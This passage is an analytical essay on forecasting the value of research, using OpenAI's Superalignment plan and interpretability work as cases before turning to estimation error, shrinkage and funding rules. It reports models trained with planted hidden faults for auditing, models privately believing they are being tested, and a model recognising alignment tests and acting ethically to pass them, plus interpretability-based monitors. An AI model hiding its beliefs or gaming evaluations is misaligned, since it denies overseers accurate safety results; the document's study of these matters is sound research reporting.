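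People train today's models partly by judging their answers, but they can't reliably judge the work of something far smarter than they are. So the team planned to have AI do much of the alignment research. They would build a system about as good at this research as a human, then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. To make sure this system was safe, the team would train it with help from other AI systems that evaluated its work. They would also search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that these methods caught them.

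OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. It gave no probability, so nobody can score the goal as a forecast. In a footnote, it said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Experts could easily disagree about whether that community has been convinced.

OpenAI also promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over the four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promise would cover only 2% of it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never got close to the promised amount and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

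The promise was hard to check in any case. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little by May 2024 without breaking its promise. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so it may have used more on the problem than this team did.

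The team lasted less than eleven months of the planned 48. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its share of computing power, so a four-year program depended heavily on one person's standing in the company.

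The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, as people would have to do with superintelligence. According to one source, the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The clearest error here concerns the continuity of resources. Suppose a four-year program has a probability $p$ of success if it keeps its funding, and a chance $q$ of losing that funding in any given year. Its real chance of success is then

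$$P = p\,(1-q)^4$$

If $p$ is 30% and $q$ is 20%, $P$ is 12%. Someone who judged the science correctly but assumed the funding was certain would overestimate the chance of success by a factor of almost 2.5.

It is unclear whether the goal was feasible. The deadline is July 2027, and another group could still solve the problem by then. The end of the team is weak evidence that four years was too short, because OpenAI never gave the plan four years or the computing power it had promised.

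OpenAI decided to put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical work for future ones, but some of the plan's ideas have continued elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since tried one of them, which was to create misaligned models deliberately. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described one such test in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. A "red team" gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several "blue teams" worked out what was wrong with it.

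Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used another deliberately misaligned model as a test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One of these Anthropic researchers, Dan Mossing, worked at OpenAI in 2023 on using AI to explain the internals of AI models, which was also part of the Superalignment plan. So people and methods outlasted the team, though Anthropic might well have done this work even if the team had never existed.

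### What interpretability researchers expected

A neural network consists of many simple units (neurons) and huge tables of numbers that connect them. Training sets these numbers, so even the developers don't know how the network reaches its answers. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studying image models found some neurons that responded to recognizable things, such as wheels or cars. They also found that the car neuron responded to wheels below the car. If the rest of the network were like this, researchers could explain all of it piece by piece.

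In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. To untangle the concepts, researchers trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity of the neurons as a sum:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

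Here $x$ is the list of the neurons' activity levels at one moment, each $d_i$ is a pattern across neurons called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature is then a single concept that a person can understand. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

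In April 2025, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own prediction was for later. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

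Researchers at Google DeepMind hoped that sparse autoencoders would make any activity inside a network readable. One of them later described the initial hopes as "very ambitious". They wanted to find problems nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and ideally decompose the network completely. They also made the testable prediction that a detector built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data.

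### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder is useful only if it lets people do something better than they could without it. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the ones in the training data. They compared detectors that used autoencoder features with linear probes, which add up the neurons' activity using learned weights. The linear probes did better and took little compute. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

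Other tests were also disappointing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods got similar results on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that they were repeatedly misled by good early results, and that the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. A progress report halfway through would therefore have given a funder too favorable a picture.

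Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, so the result was weak evidence of whether the features were good. Another reader pointed out that an autoencoder always loses some information, which puts any detector built on it at a disadvantage. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failed tasks and on other known defects of the autoencoders. The researcher added that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

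Marks's objection offers the field only limited reassurance. Marks argued that if simple methods that don't explain anything are good enough for a task, one should usually lower one's estimate of the need for interpretability as a whole, not just one's opinion of autoencoders.

The DeepMind team drew a wider conclusion in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. The team regretted measuring its 2024 progress on autoencoders by how accurately a given number of features reproduced the neurons' activity, when nobody knew what level of accuracy was enough. Like a forecast that a grantee will hire two people, this measure tracked a milestone that could be met without any payoff.

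One critic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety for that reason. Nanda and colleagues thought full reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, but that they couldn't rule it out with more time and investment.

Researchers may also see progress where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons, appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. An "MRI for AI" could mislead in the same way,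 so a convincing explanation is weak evidence until researchers have ruled out such artifacts.

Sparse autoencoders have since regained some support. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behavior, such as signs of distress or of a model noticing that it is being tested. They are still awkward to use because even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging a model's activity over a whole conversational turn before looking for features. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description 77% of the time, but they were less useful for distinguishing one turn from another.

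### New findings about individual neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the original reason for using sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including an example Cammarata had helped to find. Preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% were still not understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

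The 1.7% and 90% figures come from studies that used different models, tools and definitions, so the rise between them doesn't measure progress. But some of the difference seems to come from better tools. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* and also appeared to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool couldn't show because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata also retrained an old image model whose last layer had been almost unreadable. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

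Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what one counts as a single job. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from November 2026, gives it some independent support by finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If both are right, much of the work on autoencoders tried to separate concepts that were less mixed together than people thought. In cattle genetics, by contrast, new data made the problem look much harder. A funder who gave up on interpretability because of the 2025 tests might therefore have judged the whole field by one method. Still, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of explaining how neurons produce a decision together.

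### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already uses on its models, though Lindsey adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

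Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed one method for such a translation. One copy of a language model describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and another copy tries to recreate the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

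However, training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the translating model can invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods. This makes those examples more credible, but it would be impractical to check every description a monitor produces this way.

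Lindsey's announcement is only partly an admission of failure. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Both developments made short-term work more valuable, so a team could reasonably change its priorities even if full explanation were still on schedule.

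It is too early to say whether the old goal was infeasible or just slower to reach than people hoped. The RSV vaccine came 28 years after its target date, and until then nobody could have told whether that goal was infeasible or just late. Amodei's "MRI" isn't due until the 2030s. The deadline for his 2027 goal is close, but "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and the tools do not yet seem to meet the goal.

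Even at the end of 2027, the goal will be difficult to score, because knowing whether a tool detects most problems requires knowing how many it missed. Researchers can count the misses in tests where they planted the faults themselves. But natural problems may be harder to find than planted ones, so a tool that finds most planted faults might detect a much smaller share of natural ones.

### Benefits that nobody planned

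Interpretability researchers reply that the work has produced benefits they had not planned. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a July 2025 interview, Nanda, who heads DeepMind's interpretability team, concedes that full understanding "hasn't really panned out", but says that the field has already achieved things that are "genuinely useful for safety". Wiblin, the interviewer, describes a more modest aim of picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

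The best example came later that year, when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Without that correction, Anthropic could have taken the 0% result as evidence that the model was safe. Amodei had not mentioned this use a few months earlier, when he listed what a "brain scan" of a model might detect.

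An advance estimate based on the field's stated goals would have left out this benefit. In a comment on DeepMind's change of direction, one researcher argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done it. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both can be right, but neither view helps a funder choose between two proposals. Unplanned benefits matter for that choice only if some kinds of research produce more of them than others, and two programs are too few to show whether they do.

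It is also easy to give the original plan too much credit. Neither subtracting one pattern nor translating the network's activity into text requires a complete explanation of the network. Nanda and colleagues themselves say the field's practical successes came from a very incomplete understanding. The ambitious research trained people and produced tools they could apply to new problems, but a program that began with modest goals might have found the same uses sooner. A fair count would also have to include unplanned harm, such as making AI more capable.

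### Why two programs are not a sample

Superalignment and interpretability attracted attention because their goals were ambitious, and people miss ambitious goals most often. Even if half of all alignment programs met their goals, two picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time. These two also share researchers and have both had to adapt to the same rapid progress in AI, so they aren't two independent pieces of evidence.

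By contrast, Anthropic reports meeting a smaller goal early. In February 2026, it set out to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, who earn rewards for doing this. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system much like the automated search in OpenAI's 2023 plan. The goal was narrow, its deadline was less than a year away, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The same page lists only goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, so it doesn't show how many others are running late.

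## Errors that recur across the cases and ways to correct for them

Most forecasts that could be checked went wrong in the same few ways. In the table, "too high" means the error makes research look more valuable than it is.

| Error | Size and direction in the cases | Alignment and governance estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Time to success | Too high. Weapons took 1.5 times as long as planned, and the first RSV vaccines came 28 years late. | Shared, and more harmful, since late results may be useless. |
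| Adoption | Mostly too high. The California forecast for rbST was 2.3 times actual use, but new medicines in Bulgaria had 1.6 times as many patients as forecast. | Probably shared. The CAIS and Jones models have no separate step for adoption. |
| Counterfactual | Too high. Credit for earlier research raised the Beef CRC's ratio from 14.8 to 20.0. | Shared. None of 17 training programs had published a comparison group. |
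| Feasibility | Too high. Cattle DNA tests explained about 10% of genetic variation instead of 50%. STAR 21 overestimated 27 technologies and underestimated six. | Shared, at least in interpretability, where DeepMind gave up on full reverse-engineering. |
| Cost | Too high, because costs were too low. Weapons cost 2.4 to 3.2 times their first estimates on average. | Partly shared. A fixed grant can't overrun, but it may buy less than planned. |
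| Horizon | Too low when the cutoff comes early. It cut the Beef CRC's ratio from 9.0 to 4.9. | Either direction, by many powers of ten, depending on how much the distant future counts. |
| Selection of successes | Too high. ACIAR's assessed projects returned 51 to 1, compared with at least 4 to 1 on all its spending. | Shared. Successful alumni are more likely to answer surveys. |
| Omitted benefits or harms | Either direction. The 1985 vaccine list left out HPV, and drug sales ignore the health that patients lose elsewhere. | Shared. Jones leaves out harm, and nobody planned for interpretability to expose a model that recognized its tests. |

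Most of these errors make research look too good, but a funder who lowers every estimate to compensate will make some less accurate, because some are already too low. GiveWell's vaccination grant in Nigeria averted nearly twice as many deaths as first estimated, and most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

Underestimates are also harder to discover, because a funder who underestimates a project usually rejects it. The record of funded projects therefore makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

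Several things make these errors harder to correct in alignment research. A lower risk of catastrophe has no market price, so economists can't value it as they would a cow's extra milk. An AI catastrophe happens at most once, so forecasts of it can't be checked against many outcomes, as analysts' sales forecasts can be for 260 drugs. A safety project can also have a negative payoff, because it can speed up dangerous AI, whereas a failed cattle project mostly wastes its budget. Finally, the inputs go out of date quickly. An estimate that relied on Todd's forecast of AI progress would have been obsolete before most grants had produced anything.

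### How errors combine

The standard estimate is a product, so errors in its inputs multiply. Suppose the probability of success, the benefit per user, the number of users, the adoption rate, the funder's share and the years of use are each 20% too high. None of these errors would alarm a reviewer, but together they make the result $1.2^6 \approx 3$ times too high. If all six inputs are 20% too low, the result is about a quarter of the true value. The Beef CRC's forecast ratio was 2.2 times the later one, and six inputs that were each 14% too high would produce an error of that size.

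Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel. If each of the six inputs is independently off by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. But the errors in one estimate are rarely independent. Someone too hopeful about a project will probably be too hopeful about several of its inputs, and one setback can affect more than one of them, as the slow arrival of DNA tests did at the Beef CRC.

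Choosing a cautious value for every input overcorrects. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) gives a best guess that mosquito nets in Uganda do 18 times as much good as giving people the same money in cash, and the middle half of the range runs from 7 to 27 times. For each input, GiveWell also gives a pessimistic value, and it estimates about a one in four chance that the true value is even worse. Using the pessimistic values for four inputs (the cost per child, the life of a net, the malaria death rate and the effect of nets) cuts the result to about a quarter of the best guess. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all four are that bad or worse is 0.4%.

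### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of many estimates creates another error, even when the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will tend to disappoint. Write the estimate for project $i$ as

$$V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is its true payoff and $\varepsilon_i$ an error that averages zero. A project can come first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both play a part. If all the projects are equally good and the estimates equally noisy, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest error. With ten projects and normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high.

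| Projects compared | Winner's average overestimate, in standard deviations | Typical factor, errors as large as in drug sales forecasts | Typical factor, errors of one power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.1 | 110 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.4 | 320 |

The curse is weaker when some projects really are better. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), three projects have true payoffs one standard deviation of error apart. The winner then disappoints by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.85, and the funder picks the best project 73% of the time. With payoffs two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05 for the disappointment, because of an error in the simulation that a reader noticed.)

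If all the estimates are equally noisy, the project with the highest one is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. Unequal noise is worse because it can change which project is the best choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charitable programs whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates had an error of 50 lives for 15 well-studied programs and 200 for 15 speculative ones. The speculative programs were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A funder who considered only the well-studied programs and chose the one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

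A fixed bar has the same problem as a ranking. With titotal's numbers, a funder who accepted every estimate above 200 lives would accept about 19% of the speculative programs but only 4% of the well-studied ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) states more generally that a bar on raw scores lets in too many of the noisier candidates.

Looking at more proposals can make the choice worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulates generating many answers with an AI model and keeping the one with the highest score. With normally distributed errors, the true quality of the winner kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 512. When huge errors were more common, quality rose at first and then fell, because the top score increasingly went to a candidate with a huge error. In the worst case, where some candidates' scores were also noisier than others', the winner was worse than a random pick.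 A funder choosing among hundreds of proposals could have the same problem if a few of the estimates are wildly uncertain.

Avoiding numerical estimates doesn't help either. A grantmaker who reads 100 proposals and funds the one that feels most promising is still choosing the highest of 100 noisy estimates.

### Shrinking an estimate

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is shrinkage, which means moving each estimate toward the average of similar projects. How far to move it depends on the noise. Suppose that the true payoffs of similar projects have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that estimates add an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The estimates then have a variance of $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Their covariance with the true payoffs is just $\tau^2$, because the errors have nothing to do with the payoffs. The best straight-line prediction of the payoff from the estimate has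 a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the estimates, so

$$E[\mu \mid V] = m + w\,(V-m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

When payoffs and errors are both normally distributed, no other prediction does better. If errors vary as much as true payoffs, $w$ is one half, and the funder should move each estimate halfway to the average. If the projects are all equally good, $w$ is zero and every estimate shrinks to the average, which removes the 1.54-standard-deviation overestimate.

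In titotal's simulation, the correction cut the estimates for well-studied programs to 80% of their original values and those for speculative programs to 20%. After that, the funder picked a well-studied program 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two types about 75% of the time. When all the programs were well studied, the program it picked was as likely to be underestimated as overestimated.

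Research payoffs differ by large factors, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose that true payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, which means that about two thirds of projects are within a factor of three of the typical one. Suppose also that the estimates have an error of one full power of ten. Then

$$w = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+1^2} = 0.2$$

An estimate of 100 times the typical payoff is two powers of ten above it. Shrinkage multiplies this by 0.2, leaving 0.4 powers of ten, and $10^{0.4}$ is about 2.5. The funder should treat a project that seems 100 times as good as the typical one as about 2.5 times as good. The estimate would have to be 100,000 times the typical payoff for the corrected figure to reach ten times.

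| Error in the estimate, in powers of ten | Weight $w$ | What an estimate of 100 shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 0.35 (drug sales forecasts) | 0.67 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

Jones's two formulas give results for the first billion dollars that differ by a factor of 80, so a tenfold error isn't an extreme assumption for alignment.

The 2.5 figure is a median, but a funder who wants the highest total payoff should use the mean, which is about 4.3 because it includes a small chance of a very large success. The average project is also worth about 1.9 times as much as the typical one, so the project that seemed 100 times as good is worth about 2.2 average projects.

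The funder also has to guess how noisy each estimate is. The last model in *How much do you believe your results* shows the effect of this uncertainty. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and most trials have an error between 1 and 3, though some have much more. A result of about 2.8 is then the most convincing, because a higher one more likely comes from a very noisy trial. Even a result of 2.8 only suggests that the program is better than about 72% of the others.

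### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, made the case for such corrections in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued against multiplying several rough guesses and giving to whatever scores highest, a method that gives a shaky estimate as much weight as a solid one. Someone following it who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to walk on if they guessed that the same $1,000 might save two lives through medical research.

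Karnofsky modeled a better method on a website that ranks beers. The website treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The extra reviews are the prior, which is what one would expect of a beer before reading its reviews.

The argument bears most heavily on extravagant claims. Suppose that past actions have had an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a new action is worth $X$, but the claim is so rough that its error is also about $X$. The formula gives

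$$\frac{X}{1+X^2}$$

which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. The larger claim deserves less weight because its error grows with it. (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.) A donor who simply allows for a 99% chance that the claim is worthless would value the same two claims at 0.1 and 1. Karnofsky's point is that such discounts look cautious but don't depend on how unreliable the estimate is.

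Karnofsky had in mind, among others, people who think charities working on extinction risk must be the best because the stakes are so large. But he didn't recommend using the formula for real grants, because he thought donors could seldom quantify the prior properly. He thought they would do better to rely on judgment and on conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support.

### Heavy tails

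The normal model treats an extremely large payoff as almost impossible. If true payoffs have a heavy tail, with extreme values much more common than under a bell curve, the formula can shrink estimates for the best projects far too much. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that donors should adjust their estimates, but replied that the right prior isn't always normal or log-normal. Even health programs in poor countries don't quite fit these distributions, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

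In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues describe experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a few outlying ideas produced a large share of the gains. They recommend shrinking small effects strongly, because most of them are luck, and shrinking outliers very little, because an effect that large is probably real. If an idea becomes five times as expensive to implement, the measured effect needed to justify it rises by only about half, whereas it would rise fivefold under a normal prior centered on zero. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which shrinkage with a normal prior did worse than no correction when the tails were very heavy. A hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimates in every case.

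Research payoffs probably have heavy tails, since three clusters of projects produced 96% of ACIAR's convincing benefits. Working with logarithms accounts for some of this, but perhaps not enough.

Still, a heavy tail justifies trusting a high estimate only if the estimate is fairly accurate. Suppose that 99 projects in 100 have the typical payoff and one has 100 times that, and a funder sees an estimate of 100 times the typical payoff. If the error is half a power of ten, there is a 97% chance that this is the exceptional project, so the funder can mostly trust the estimate. If the error is a full power of ten, the chance is only 7%, because ordinary projects with lucky estimates greatly outnumber exceptional ones. The expected payoff is then about eight times the typical one, which is more than the normal model gives but far less than the estimate.

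Bing has good reason to trust its outliers, because a typical experiment has 20 million users and the company knows how large the random error is. An alignment funder who multiplies five guesses doesn't know how large the error in the result is. The errors may also have heavy tails, in which case a very high estimate is only weak evidence of a high payoff.

### The prior is also a guess

Shrinkage requires an average payoff and a spread, and nobody has measured either for most philanthropy. David Barry, another reader of Karnofsky's post, showed how much depends on the spread. He started with an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease, and assumed this was among the best 5% of programs. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if charities' cost-effectiveness mostly ranges over four powers of ten, but $260 if it ranges over only one.

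The example of the project that looks 100 times as good is just as sensitive to the assumed spread of true payoffs. If their standard deviation is 0.25 powers of ten instead of 0.5, the estimate shrinks to 1.3 times as good. If it is one power of ten, the estimate shrinks to 10 times as good.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former GiveWell analyst for Coverage Critic, considers shrinkage an excellent solution for organizations with plenty of data on both forecasts and results. Without such data, it argues, shrinkage replaces one problem with another that is no easier. Some people treat every outcome as equally likely when they lack data, but not knowing the probabilities doesn't justify assuming they are equal. The article instead suggests assessing an opportunity with several different models and favoring work whose results the funder can observe.

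The corrected estimate also depends on which projects count as similar. Someone who shrinks an alignment grant's estimated payoff toward that of the average charity will conclude that the grant is fairly ordinary. Shrinking it toward the average alignment grant avoids this, but nobody knows what the average alignment grant achieves.

GiveWell compromises by adjusting individual inputs, because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final ratio is. For example, it keeps only 13% of the income gain that one study found from treating children for worms and 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths, but it takes the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value. GiveWell acknowledges that it can't tell whether these adjustments are right, since it seldom observes the true values. titotal worries that GiveWell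 still judges each program in isolation and doesn't adjust for having chosen the programs with the highest estimates.

These objections make the size of the correction uncertain, but they are a poor reason to skip it. With an error of a factor of ten, the corrected figure for the seemingly exceptional project ranged from 1.3 to 10, depending on the prior. Anyone who leaves the estimate at 100 is assuming that it contains no error, which is less plausible than any of those priors.

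A funder can also get some of the missing data by having two teams independently estimate the same 30 grants. The correlation between their results is an estimate of $w$. For grant reviewers, this is the reliability of a single score, which was 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund, so a funder there should keep about a quarter of the distance between one reviewer's score and the average. But two teams can agree because they share a mistake, so the correlation is more likely to overstate $w$ than to understate it. The method can work well when there are many similar cases. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) shows that a prior estimated from the data is good at picking a set with a high total value, even when it is hard to tell which items are the best.

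Alignment projects can also do harm, and a logarithmic scale can't represent negative payoffs, so the funder has to estimate the chance of harm separately. If a project has an 80% chance of producing 2.5 units of value and a 20% chance of doing 2.5 units of damage, its expected value is 1.5 units.

### Funding rules that rely less on estimates

Some funding rules work even when the estimates are poor, but the evidence for these rules is mostly indirect, and most of them take time that alignment funders may not have.

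With staged grants, the funder pays for a small first step and decides about the rest after seeing the results. Suppose a $10 million project has a 10% chance of producing $60 million in benefits. Funding all of it returns an average of 60 cents per dollar. If the first $1 million goes to a pilot that every project that will succeed passes, but only a fifth of those that will fail, the expected cost falls to $3.5 million and the return rises to $1.70 per dollar. If four fifths of the failures passed, the return would be only about 70 cents. Early results can be that misleading, as researchers testing sparse autoencoders found.

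A review helps most if the funder is prepared to stop paying, as GiveWell was with the water dispensers. The Beef CRC's mid-term review came with four years left, but Griffith and colleagues report that simple changes to the research plan, or a shift toward other work, couldn't make up the loss. In alignment, delay also reduces the return. If a pilot adds a year, and there is a 20% chance each year that the decisive moment comes first, the return in the example drops from $1.70 to about $1.40, which is still far better than funding everything at once.

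Funding several projects at once takes more money but less time than trying them one after another. If five independent projects each have a 20% chance of solving a problem, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The gain is smaller when the projects depend on the same assumption. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each project has a 40% chance of success if it is, each project still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46%. So the funder should choose approaches that would fail for different reasons. Having different approaches helped the Beef CRC. Its bet on a few powerful genes failed, but its management methods and other non-genetic work supplied 71% of its benefits.

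Spreading the money also weakens the optimizer's curse. Among ten equally good projects, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by 1.54 standard deviations on average, while the top five are overestimated by an average of 0.74. Spreading the money is probably the most useful rule when time is short, though five teams need more mentors and managers than one, and the alignment field has too few of both.

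Paying for information means spending money to improve an estimate before acting on it. If a funder picks the best-looking of ten projects, its true payoff will typically exceed that of an ordinary project by

$$1.54\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

powers of ten. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the winner is worth 2.2 ordinary projects if the error is one power of ten, and 3.5 if the error is half that. Halving the error thus raises the payoff by almost 60%, which on a large grant would pay for a lot of investigation. It takes four equally good, independent estimates to halve the error by averaging. A better source can do more, like the study in Kenya that revealed how few people used the dispensers.

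Waiting for information can be better than acting now, even when acting now has a positive expected value. Butler and Henriques model a farmer who can start using rbST at once or wait to see whether it is profitable. Waiting may be the better choice because the farmer avoids the cost if profits turn out to be low. But for an alignment funder who faces a 20% yearly chance that the decisive moment comes first, a delay of about two years would cancel the gain from halving the error.

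A partial lottery, like the one suggested for NIH grants, makes sense when the estimates can't separate the finalists. Suppose the finalists' true payoffs have a spread of only 0.1 powers of ten, while the error in the estimates is still one power. Picking the finalist with the highest estimate out of ten then gains about 4% over picking one at random. The screening matters more than the draw, because among unscreened proposals with a spread of 0.5 powers, the same lottery would give up more than half of the attainable payoff.

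Drawing lots is fast, and it creates the comparison group that alignment training programs lack. A program that chose among its borderline applicants by lottery could later compare those who got in with those who didn't. The results would take a year or more, but the program could keep running in the meantime.

A funder that pays for results after they are achieved doesn't have to predict who will succeed. GiveWell did this when it ran a contest for criticism of its own estimates and awarded $20,000 to each of two first-place entries. In one of them, Noah Haber argued that GiveWell was neglecting the optimizer's curse and should rank programs by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell rejected that proposal because it already adjusts its inputs and feared correcting twice, but it agreed to show ranges for its main inputs. Anthropic similarly pays bounties to people who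 get around its safeguards, and in that case the company can test whether an attack succeeds.

Few alignment results are that easy to verify. Rewards also move the forecasting problem to the researchers, who must decide whether the work is worth starting and pay for it themselves. If a $1 million project has a 10% chance of success, the reward must be $10 million for them to break even on average. If they also discount by 20% a year and expect to wait three years, it must be over $17 million. A small team without savings couldn't take that risk, however good its idea. Rewards also can't undo the harm from a project that makes AI more dangerous.
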